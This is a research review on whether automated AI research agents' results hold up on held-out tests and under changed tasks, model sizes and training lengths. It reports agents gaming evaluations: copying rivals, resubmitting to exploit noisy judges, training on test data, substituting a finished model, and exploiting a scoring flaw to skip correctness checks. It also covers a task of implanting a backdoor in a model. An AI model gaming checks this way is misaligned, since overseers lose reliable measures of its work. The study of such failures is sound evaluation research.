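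Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern when nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

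Some of those errors may not be real mistakes, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and the sample deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. Kohli adjusted for this disagreement and found that it explained only a small part of the gap, but the adjustment was coarse.

These numbers don't apply directly to held-out environments. Judges looking at the same item have more in common than tests with different tasks and scoring rules, so five well-chosen environments could be less correlated than five judges. The joint miss rate also depends on more than the average correlation. If flaws varied smoothly in how hard they were to detect, following a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.21 would give a joint miss rate of 1.2% instead of 4.2%. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors shared by most judges and errors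 concentrated in a small group call for different ways of combining votes.

A team could measure the correlation between its environments by planting known flaws in methods and recording which tests miss which flaws. It would probably learn a lot, but only about flaws it had thought to plant.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Research with a clear score can also involve judgement, as in three case studies at Arcadia Impact. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard of held-out scores, typically for about 16 hours, and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Partway through, the researchers also copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without a competition. Another model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

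The first task was to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing members of a bundle. The score was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had done useful work. The questioning revealed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public score and was optimising the held-out score directly. A third had decided that differences in the held-out score were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. The researcher had missed the cheating, though it did little damage to the overall result.

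In the second run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that would survive later training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer guide them. They built harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. The researchers consider this the most successful of the three runs and suspect that losing the score freed the agents to pursue the real aim. A single task is weak evidence for that explanation, although a rerun had the same outcome. The result also took effort to verify because the agents' descriptions of their work had become almost unreadable.

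The third task had no obvious measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, and began resubmitting it in the hope of a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring and provided their own draft, but the agents went back to resubmitting each time. The assignment may have encouraged this by fixing the conclusion in advance.

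People judge these logs both too generously and too harshly. The researcher on the first run was too generous, while a researcher dismissed a rerun of the third task as worthless although it contained stretches of real work. In one stretch, an agent that had restarted with an empty memory began collecting data from a research forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The Arcadia team suggests that people who already have an impression of a run ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. Questioning an agent has its own weakness, because the agent could lie.

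The reruns are also relevant to the problem of correlated evidence. The two runs of the blog-post task used different Claude models, but both examined the same evaluation software, counted how many of its code changes Claude had written, and used that count as their main evidence, though nobody had suggested this approach. A reader who saw only the two finished posts might take their agreement as independent confirmation.

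For Bowkis and colleagues, the first run is more worrying because the task looked crisp and the errors were still easy to miss. However, the Arcadia researchers did find them with a fairly simple method. The case studies show that reading the score and skimming the logs is inadequate, but not that the errors were impossible to find.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

The fullest reply came a year before the paper, in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi believes it partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one so good. The same story would be much weaker evidence if it came from a far cleverer suspect. Similarly, a manager's code review that catches honest mistakes but misses deliberately hidden ones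 can still be adequate if the manager has good reason to trust the programmer.

Held-out scores mostly measure the output. Carlsmith would add evidence about the agents themselves, from studying their behaviour and from tools that reveal some of their internal reasoning. For example, people can run a held-out test on the researcher instead of the method. If they can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3.

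Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number. What he calls normal science may have no such number, but researchers keep testing the ideas with experiments and mathematics. People can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by argument, and they have a poor record of settling disputes there. Carlsmith places much of alignment research in normal science. For instance, an explanation of why a model deceives predicts the results of further experiments. People have evaluated physics and biology fairly well this way, so he expects them to manage with automated normal science too, at least when the agents are about as good as the best human researchers and aren't scheming.

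Success there could help with the rest, because large numbers of automated experimenters could test methods of scalable oversight. These methods use AI to extend people's ability to judge difficult work, for example by splitting a question into parts or having two models debate it. Bowkis and colleagues answer that some of the parts will still need difficult judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. Carlsmith, who also has doubts, thinks a large team of ordinary crowd workers would struggle to assess new research in string theory, even with the task divided up and AI systems debating in front of them.

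The two sides are close on the final safety verdict. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also accepts that the stakes differ from those in ordinary research, since developers can try again after a failed training run but may not be able to after a badly mistaken safety case.

### What remains in dispute

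The people who build automated researchers make narrower claims than their critics sometimes suppose. Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems with a gradable outcome, and Anthropic says that it chose weak-to-strong supervision because a single objective measure made it unusually easy to automate. Responding directly to the institute's paper, Chen and colleagues argue that they use a benchmark to determine whether a fix works, so fallible human judgement can't let an error through in their experiments. They add that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

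That reply works for a narrow claim, such as that a method reduces compliance with disguised harmful requests on a given set of tests. It is less convincing as a general defence, because people still chose the benchmarks and decided what counted as the same failure. The builders partly concede this, since Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

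In the longer term, Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, and it suggests trying this on Claude's ability to scope research projects. For this to work, success on gradable tasks would have to carry over to tasks that nobody can grade. No held-out environment can test that directly, because scoring it would require answers that nobody has.

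The table applies both positions to claims a team might make after a successful held-out test. Neither side gives such a list, so the entries are inferred from their arguments.

| Claim | Bowkis and colleagues | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| The gain holds on new cases of a measurable failure | Supported | Supported |
| The gain holds on the other models and tasks tested | Supported for those cases | Supported, and a basis for further predictions |
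| The model is honest in general | Weakly supported, since the tests may share a blind spot | Increasingly supported as predictions survive varied experiments |
| An agent's judgement is sound where nobody can check it | Not established | Indirectly supported by checkable tasks and evidence about the agent |
| The next model is safe to deploy | Not established by any set of scores alone | Not established without a partly conceptual argument |

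The sharpest disagreement is over general honesty and unchecked judgement. Carlsmith's case depends on experiments exposing wrong ideas before they do harm, as they usually have in physics. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experiments on weaker models will expose the errors that matter for stronger ones. If a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the earlier experiments would remain mostly relevant, but a new ability, such as manipulating its own training, could invalidate many of them at once.

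Part of this disagreement can be tested by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, then comparing the agents' judgements with what the researchers eventually learned. They also suggest using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, to see whether oversight methods bring the non-experts closer to the right answer. Both would be held-out environments for judgement, but they would be skewed towards questions that somebody has answered, and agents may do worse on questions that nobody has.

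## Do automated gains survive a change of task, model size or training budget?

Most automated machine learning research is easier to score than alignment research. When an agent improves an image classifier or speeds up the training of a language model, researchers can test the result under new conditions and measure how much of the gain remains. Several teams did this in 2026. Some changed the data, others changed the model or the length of training, and two examined the effect of running a search for longer. Exact settings often stopped working under new conditions. The ideas behind them seem to have carried over better, especially when someone adjusted them first.

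### New datasets for a discovered algorithm

Researchers tested automatically discovered learning rules on unfamiliar tasks well before language models could do research. In 2020, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind ran an automated search for a reinforcement learning rule, the procedure by which a program learns from trial and error. The search used only toy problems such as small grid worlds, but programs that learned by the resulting rule also made real progress on Atari video games. In 2025 the team published a successor developed on the Atari games themselves. It beat existing rules on Atari, and several leading rules on benchmarks not used in the search.

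Most benchmarks for language-model agents that write algorithms as code score each algorithm on the same dataset the agent used to develop it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which generates tasks where the agent experiments on one group of datasets and its algorithm is then tested on another group that the agent knows nothing about. DiscoGen writes the test code only after the agent has finished its search, so the agent cannot see it beforehand.

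In one DiscoGen example, the agent writes the loss function and the network for a reinforcement learning program. It can experiment on Ant, a simulated walking robot, and Freeway, a simple video game. DiscoGen then uses the agent's code to train networks from scratch on a different robot, Pusher, and a survival game, Craftax, so only the algorithm carries over.

For a research area with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of possible tasks is

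N = 6b(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

Three scoring objectives and two starting points give six combinations. The agent may have to write any non-empty set of the m parts, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 choices. Each dataset can go to the search, to the test or to neither, as long as the search and the test each get at least one. Multiplying these counts gives 1,679,400 tasks for image classification, which has four parts and nine datasets. The total over 14 research areas is about 99 billion, but 98% of these tasks belong to one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The total is also a poor measure of variety, because the more than a million image classification tasks all use the same nine datasets.

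Goldie and colleagues picked a small fixed set of tasks, DiscoBench, and used it to test agents built on three open models. They compared the agents' algorithms with the standard code that the agents were meant to improve on. The results are Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.

| Source of the algorithm | Rating on the search datasets | Rating on unseen datasets |
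|---|---|---|
| Standard code | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

On the usual Elo scale, these ratings imply that DeepSeek's algorithms would beat the standard code in about 36% of comparisons on the search datasets and 30% on unseen ones. Devstral2's share falls from 26% to 22%, while GPT-OSS's rises from 20% to 23%. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting to the search datasets, but the evidence is weak. The standard code's rating rises on unseen datasets, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (1109–1150 and 1120–1166). On the hardest tasks, where agents had to write every part, its rating fell on unseen data, but so few runs succeeded that the ratings are very imprecise.

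A more basic problem is that the agents' algorithms were usually worse than the standard code even on the search datasets. Since there was no improvement on average, DiscoBench has so far measured whether mediocre algorithms get worse on new data. Running it with agents that can beat the standard code would give much better evidence about whether improvements survive.

One clear failure was that agents often wrote code specific to the search datasets, for example by hard-coding the data's dimensions. Such code can crash when the data have a different shape. The agent could usually catch this itself with a single trial run on a second dataset.

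### When the researcher is what transfers

An improvement to the agent can also carry over to new tasks, even if the agent's individual discoveries do not. Goldie and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the instructions for a DeepSeek agent 30 times. Depending on the condition, the revisions drew on results from one, 5, 10 or 30 tasks.

| Tasks used to revise the instructions | Search datasets, familiar areas | Unseen datasets, familiar areas | Unseen datasets, new areas |
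|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

More tasks led to better ratings on unseen datasets, both in familiar research areas and in new ones. The improvement was smaller in new areas, where the confidence intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap slightly. Ratings on the search datasets did not show this trend. A team that looked only at those ratings would have chosen the instructions based on five tasks, which scored 89 points lower than the 30-task version on unseen datasets in familiar areas.

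Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) found a similar benefit from training on varied tasks in *ML-AutoResearch*. They generated 555 research tasks, recorded GPT-5 working on them, and trained small Qwen3 models to imitate its better attempts. On MLGym, a separate benchmark of machine learning research, the trained models scored 5.7% to 9.1% higher than the originals. These results support using varied tasks to improve an automated researcher, but they don't show whether the methods it finds will work elsewhere.

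### A larger model and a harder dataset

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* reports three reversals, including the mixup reversal described at the start. The agent's small setting was CIFAR-10 and its large one was CIFAR-100. The table gives each technique's effect on accuracy in percentage points. Drop-path randomly skips parts of the network during training.

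| Technique | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path | −0.46 | +0.60 |

All three techniques are forms of regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 only 500, and the second network was almost four times as large, so it could memorise more easily. The three reversals may therefore be a single finding, that the small setting needed less regularisation than the large one. An agent that had recorded this reason along with the setting "mixup off" could have predicted all three.

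Some of these effects are too small to trust on their own. If the accuracies come from the usual 10,000 test images, and one version of the CIFAR-10 network is right where another is wrong on 5% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 points. The effect of label smoothing is smaller than that, and the effect of mixup is about three times the standard error. On CIFAR-100, where networks make more mistakes, a disagreement rate of 12% would give a standard error of 0.35 points. The reversal for mixup is therefore the best supported, and the one for label smoothing is the least. The agent also trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs add uncertainty.

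Besides the model and the dataset, the researchers also changed the augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures) and the length of training between the two phases. They acknowledge that these two extra changes may explain part of the reversals.

In both settings, however, a deeper network beat a wider one with the same number of parameters. The agent's CIFAR-100 design also trained successfully on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and reached 79.0% accuracy. But nobody trained the agent's original design on ImageNet for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from the earlier phases survived. Only two of the 18 changes that the agent tried on ImageNet helped.

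The researchers propose labelling every accepted finding with the scale, dataset, number of training epochs and type of augmentation under which the agent validated it. Whenever one of these changed, the system would automatically retest the most important findings. The median training run took about 2.5 hours, so ten retests of that length would take only roughly a day of a ten-week programme, though runs on larger models take longer.

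A label records the conditions under which a finding held, but not which of them the finding depended on. If the dataset changed, an agent with a hundred labelled findings would still have to guess which ones to retest first. Adding a short explanation of why the finding held to each label would help, as the regularisation example suggests, provided the agent treated the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

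These reversals contrast with the larger-model replications by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which gains persisted for all ten failings. One likely reason is that their effects were larger, and a slight change in conditions can reverse a small effect much more easily than a large one. Their methods removed a large part of a failing that the original model plainly had, whereas the settings here changed accuracy by less than a point in a network that already worked well.

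### From ten minutes of training to an hour

Automated researchers usually train each candidate for only a few minutes because they need to try so many, while real training runs last far longer. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this difference. Its agents edit a program that trains a small language model from scratch on one GPU for up to ten minutes. In each search, they can run up to 100 experiments to improve one of nine kinds of efficiency, such as parameter count or memory use.

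A program qualifies only if the model it trains scores below 1.05 bits per byte on held-out text. Bits per byte is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte, so lower is better. Among qualifying programs, the one that uses the least of the target resource wins.

Chen, Ge and colleagues retrained six winning programs from scratch for an hour without changing them. Two came from searches to minimise training time, two from searches to minimise the number of training tokens, and two from searches to minimise the number of model updates. They also trained the original reference program for an hour. The table shows how much less of its target resource each winning program had used after 30 minutes than the reference needed to reach the same quality.

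| Target of the search | Search system | Saving at 30 minutes | Ahead of the reference until | Bits per byte after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference program) | None | | | 0.9295 |
| Training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | about 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | about 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Training tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | about 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
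| Training tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | about 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | not given | 0.9409 |
| Updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | not given | 0.9365 |

The advantage lasted four to five times as long as the original training runs, but all six programs finished behind the reference. The main cause appears to be the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes with each update. Training programs usually lower it towards the end. In the AutoScientists program for training time, it reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model scored 0.9647 bits per byte after both 30 and 60 minutes. GEAR's learning rate fell to 2% of its peak after about 27 minutes, and its model improved only from 0.9593 to 0.9478 in the second half hour.

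The programs suited short training runs because the searches that produced them rewarded reaching 1.05 bits per byte quickly and gave no credit for quality after an hour. A team that needs a usable model within half an hour would keep a large gain, but a team with an hour to train would do better with the reference.

A simple follow-up would stretch each program's learning-rate schedule to fill the hour and change nothing else. If the programs then beat the reference, the search had found better ways to train, but their schedules had ended too early. If they still lost, the ideas would probably suit only short runs.

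Chen, Ge and colleagues instead collected the ideas from all their searches into a library and started a new search for quality, with an hour of training per candidate. The agent could choose, combine and rewrite the ideas. Its best program reached 0.9112 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for the reference, with the same number of parameters. Its training loss was also 2.8% lower than the reference's for the same amount of computation.

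This suggests that ideas from ten-minute runs can help in longer ones once an agent has adapted them. But some of the improvement may come from searching again under the new conditions. A search with the same budget but no library would show how much the old ideas contributed. The result also needs a test on text that the new search never used for scoring.

The performance of the search systems also depended on the model running them. AutoScientists had the highest overall rating of seven systems with Claude Opus 5, but came fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. It stopped after 30 experiments on average with Astra, compared with 85 with Opus 5. A team that picks a search system because of its published results should therefore check that those results came from the model it plans to use.

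### More search on the same development data

A search can also lose a good result by running for too long, even if the task and model stay the same. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, for example, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of related tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. An agent could submit many solutions and see their scores on development data, but it had to choose one as final. The researchers then scored every submission on hidden test data.

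In one task, an agent running the model Kimi K3 had to find a formula that predicted a quantity from several inputs. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. After seven minutes the agent had a fairly simple formula with an R² of 0.961 on the development data and 0.593 on the hidden test. It then added terms until the development score reached 0.99979, and chose this version, which had an R² of −1.354 on the hidden test.

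Half of the hidden score came from inputs outside the range of the training and development data. R² cannot exceed 1, so an average of −1.354 means the score on those inputs was −3.7 or lower. The extra terms made the formula fit the visible data almost perfectly but predict very inaccurately outside their range.

A larger development set from the same range would probably not have helped, because no input in that range would have exposed the problem. The agent could have set aside its most extreme inputs and checked each new formula on them. Those inputs would have been a small held-out environment, and the earlier formula might have scored better on them.

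A forecasting task went wrong in a similar way. An agent running GPT-5.6-Sol had to predict energy data, and within five minutes it had a model with an error of 0.545 on the hidden test. Further tuning reduced the error on the development data from 0.453 to 0.417, but the final model's error on the hidden test was 1.049. The hidden data came from a later period, and the agent's development data evidently wasn't similar enough to it.

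Qin and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Their main experiment compared agents that kept their files and memory from earlier tasks with agents that started afresh. Poor final choices were a serious problem in individual tasks, but they were about equally common with and without memory and did not explain the overall results.

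In the same experiment, lessons from earlier tasks mostly helped agents reach a good solution sooner, and did little to improve the best solution they eventually found. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory were ahead by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the others had almost caught up, and the lead was 1.2 points.

Two forecasting tasks suggest why. In one, an agent had notes from earlier tasks about data that repeated every 96 steps. It checked the new data, found a cycle of 288 steps and kept the rest of the approach. Its first model had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 for an agent with notes from unrelated tasks. In the other task, the notes seemed to describe the agent's exact dataset, including the best known method. The agent followed them and ended with an error of 0.588, while an agent with unrelated notes explored more widely and reached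 0.543. Notes from earlier work seem most useful when the agent treats them as suggestions to test.

### Heavier training and very small tests

In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) let agents improve an open model with 35 billion parameters by changing its training data, its training settings and the software around it. They then looked at ten cases in which an agent had compared a version of the model with one trained less or not at all, using the same tasks and software. The version with more training scored lower in eight cases. In one, training on more data reduced the number of solved tasks from 11 of 30 to 9. Some agents responded by submitting barely trained models.

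Eight out of ten is weak evidence, because a result at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 5% of the time if heavier training made no difference on average. The individual differences were also often only two or three tasks. In another run, training raised a model's score on programming tasks from 0.344 to 0.600. Meng and colleagues conclude only that more training is not a reliable default.

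They also describe a gain that disappeared on a larger set of tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, acted as the researcher and tried to improve itself. It tested several versions of itself on six tasks. The original scored 0.582 and the best version, trained on 472 examples, scored 0.750. On all 37 benchmark tasks, the original scored 0.567 and this version scored 0.563.

The gain on six tasks was only one extra task solved, and the agent had picked the best of several versions, so luck alone could explain it. There may never have been a real improvement for the change to 37 tasks to undo. Retesting the original and chosen versions on the same six tasks, with new attempts, would have taken little work and might have revealed this.

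RSIGym is also a poor guide to transfer in general. Its agents could see the benchmark tasks during development, so even the final scores are not held-out results.

### Which changes break a gain

The studies differ in what they searched for and how they measured success, so the table describes each study's outcomes in its own terms.

| Study | What the search produced | What changed in the test | What happened to the gain |
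|---|---|---|---|
| Goldie and colleagues | Parts of learning algorithms | Datasets | Ratings fell for two of three models, but none had beaten the standard code |
| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* | Training settings for an image classifier | Model, dataset and training procedure | Three settings reversed, and a preference for deeper networks held |
| Chen, Ge and colleagues | Efficient training programs | Training time, from 10 to 60 minutes | All six programs led for a while and finished behind |
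| Chen, Ge and colleagues | A library of ideas | Training time, followed by a new search | The new program beat the reference |
| Qin and colleagues | A formula for one dataset | Range of the inputs | R² fell from 0.593 to −1.354 after further search |
| Meng and colleagues | A retrained language model | Number of tasks, from 6 to 37 | A gain of 0.168 became a loss of 0.004 |

Longer training caused the most consistent failures, with all six programs falling behind. This may also be the easiest problem to fix, because much of it seems to come from one schedule. The most severe failure came after the range of the data changed. Switching datasets within the same research area did the least visible harm, although DiscoBench had few real gains to test.

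The effect of model size alone remains unclear. The architecture study changed the dataset along with the model, and the Sonnet 4 attempt changed the training system as well. The gains persisted in the larger-model replications, which come closest to isolating the effect of model size.

In several of these cases, the failure came from a number that suited only one setting, such as the time at which the learning rate reaches zero, the amount of regularisation or the length of a cycle in the data. The underlying idea often remained useful once an agent had re-estimated the number. This pattern rests on a handful of examples, but it suggests an easy precaution. Before testing a method in a new setting, a team can list every number in it that depends on the size of the model, the data or the training run, and adjust those first.

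That precaution also makes the studies hard to compare. Chen, Ge and colleagues retrained their six programs without adjustment, while Wen and colleagues retuned their methods before trying them on mathematics and coding. A method that fails without adjustment might have passed with a little tuning. But tuning is itself a search, and it can create a gain that the original method never had. The comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same amount of tuning.

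Counting published cases can't give a reliable estimate of the failure rate either. Teams whose methods fail to transfer have less reason to write about them, which makes transfer look more common than it is. Studies of agents' mistakes have the opposite bias. The architecture paper lists the three settings that reversed but gives no count of the findings that held up when the agent retested them, and Qin and colleagues picked their two examples because they were failures.

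### An experiment that could settle the question

A better study would start with about 30 methods from one search, chosen from the whole range of scores and not just the top. It would test each method in eight settings, covering every combination of two tasks, two model sizes and two training times. In each setting, the researchers would run both the method and the baseline twice, once unchanged and once after the same fixed amount of retuning. A few human-designed methods would serve as a control, as in the production experiment proposed for Sonnet 4.

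For each new setting, the researchers could then fit a line

y = a + bx,

where x is a method's gain in the search setting and y is its gain in the new one. If b is 1, differences between methods carry over in full, and if b is 0, the search score says nothing about performance in the new setting. The constant a shows whether all the methods gain or lose together. Comparing b across the eight settings would show whether the task, the model size or the training time does the most damage, and whether combinations are worse than single changes.

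The researchers would have to measure x again with new training runs before fitting the line. Otherwise, luck in the search scores would make transfer look worse than it is. If half the variation in those scores were noise, b would be about 0.5 even for methods whose gains carried over completely.

Such a study is feasible with small models. Testing 30 methods in eight settings would take 2,640 runs if each method got, in every setting, three runs unchanged, five for retuning and three for the final measurement. If half of the runs last ten minutes and the other half last one hour, as in *Auto-Research Arena*, the total is 1,540 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with about 2,400 for the architecture study.

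If the methods failed when unchanged but recovered after retuning, teams could keep searching with small models and short runs, and plan to retune afterwards. If retuning didn't help, the discoveries would be specific to the search conditions, and agents would have to search in conditions much closer to deployment.

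## Can an evaluation environment stay hidden from the search?

A transfer test is informative only if the new setting had no influence on the search. Test material can get into the training data, and agents can find it in files or on the web. Repeated scoring can gradually reveal it, and people may revise a method after it fails the test. Even if nothing leaks, a trained model may recognise a test and behave differently than in real use.

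### Test material in the training data

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave AI agents a small base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Each agent had unrestricted internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor to train the model to do well on a particular benchmark. The leading agents tried all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks three times each. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data, changing the scoring code, or submitting a different model.

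An AI judge inspected the code from each run, and any run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score. In an extended round of testing, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. The agent with the highest overall score, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, received 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of those flags came from its 12 runs on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. An average rate of 14% can therefore hide a benchmark on which most runs were flagged.

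Rank and colleagues describe four ways test material reached the training data. The table adds a judgement on whether a text-matching filter would catch each one.

| How test material entered the training | Would a text filter catch it? |
|---|---|
| The agent trained on the benchmark's own questions | Yes |
| The agent copied test questions into data it presented as its own | Yes, unless it reworded them |
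| The agent wrote new examples to match the test's questions or marking criteria | Mostly not |
| The agent used a public dataset containing problems derived from the benchmark | Only if the wording stayed close |

In all four cases, the score partly measures preparation for particular questions, so it overstates how well the model would do on others. In a fifth kind of violation, an agent that had failed to train a working model submitted the developer's finished version instead, so the score did not measure the agent's training method at all.

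Some contamination may be accidental. The public copy of BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call software functions, stores its test questions under the label "train". An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them, apparently without recognising them as test questions. Agents can also lose track of instructions during a long run. One agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with a commercial model, then did so about four and a half hours later, probably after the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

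Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, because the top-scoring agent was flagged the most. But the second-place agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, was never flagged. The judge may also have missed well-concealed violations, so the counts don't reliably show how the true violation rate changes with ability.

Agents could score their models on the target benchmark throughout the ten hours, and the judge's instructions allowed them to read the benchmark's questions, so even a run without flags was not a final test. Many of the rules seem to have followed specific failures. After one agent altered the scoring code in early trials and another downloaded a finished model, the researchers changed the instructions and added the judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later study of shortcuts in machine learning tasks, also interprets several of the rules as patches.

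### A flaw in the evaluator

Hiding the test questions does not help if the program that scores the answers is faulty. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its agents had sped up 186 of 250 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. It reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times and said some operations ran at least 50 times faster.

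Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels had found a flaw in the evaluation code. The system had exploited the way the evaluator handled memory and, in a number of cases, avoided the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Without that check, a kernel that skipped the computation could still get a high score for speed.

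Members of the company later examined KernelBench, the task set they had used. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. When tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded, the average fell to 1.49 times. Both figures are for the new system, so they do not correct the original announcement.

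New test cases can expose a different kind of flaw. All the standard KernelBench inputs lie between 0 and 1. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a kernel that returns its input unchanged passes the test. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written such a kernel, with a reported speed-up of 374 times. They retested the models' kernels on larger, smaller and negative inputs. They also compared the kernels' speed with that of ordinary software using the chip's standard acceleration, which the original baseline had not used.

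GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times, so its kernels were on average slower than the ordinary software. Most of the fall came from using a fairer baseline, and the new inputs affected 11.6% of problems. The largest error therefore came from the original, less fair baseline rather than from cheating, and hiding the inputs from the start would not have fixed it.

Such flaws are common in this field. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes apparent speed-ups of over 1,000 times that arose because the evaluator reused its inputs, which let a kernel return stored answers. While preparing baselines for *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, its developers flagged 14.5% of agent submissions for reward hacking.

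### When people revise a method after a poor result

People can also let a test influence a search, even if the test stays private. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how tempting this can be on ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot follows written instructions, such as putting a chilled pan on a counter. ALFRED has two sets of rooms, validation and test, that do not appear in the training data. Researchers can test on the validation rooms as often as they like, but for the test rooms they must send their results to a private server that accepts one submission per account per week.

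| Model | Success in unseen validation rooms | Success in unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| LWIT | 9.70% | 8.37% |
| ABP | 12.55% | 15.43% |
| Kim and colleagues' model | 13.8% | 8.57% |

Their model led in the validation rooms, 1.25 points ahead of ABP, but trailed ABP by almost 7 points in the second set of rooms. They had used the validation rooms to choose the model's design and training length, and suspect that these choices suited those particular rooms. Luck probably contributed as well, since the same model's success rate varied by about 3 points between training runs, more than its lead over ABP.

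Kim and colleagues published the poor result, but they believe researchers usually keep changing a model until it does well on the test and report only the final version. A limit of one attempt a week slows this down but still allows 52 attempts a year. An operator who restarts an automated search whenever the held-out score is poor does the same thing.

The private server also made the failure difficult to analyse. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the results of several versions of each model, which would give a more reliable ranking but take more computing power.

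### Choosing among ten finished methods

A held-out test can become a selection set even if nothing leaks and no method is revised. Suppose a team has ten finished methods, each with a true gain of 5 points. The team tests each one once in a held-out environment, where the measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and reports the best result. On average, the best of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the reported gain is about 8.1 points, of which 3.1 are luck.

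The team could instead choose using half the questions and report the score on the other half. That removes the bias, but the random error in the reported gain rises from 2 points to about 2.8. Alternatively, the team could fix in advance a selection rule that uses only scores from the search.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, took the second approach. Each of their four agents submitted one model, and their rule was to pick the one that scored best on the tasks used in the search. That model scored 46.7 on the held-out tasks. Another scored 47.2, but switching to it would have meant using the held-out tasks for selection. The difference between the two scores had a standard error of 0.7 points. If all four models were equally good and the differences between the others were similarly uncertain, the best score would exceed the average by about 0.5 points through luck alone.

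### How Athanor protected its test

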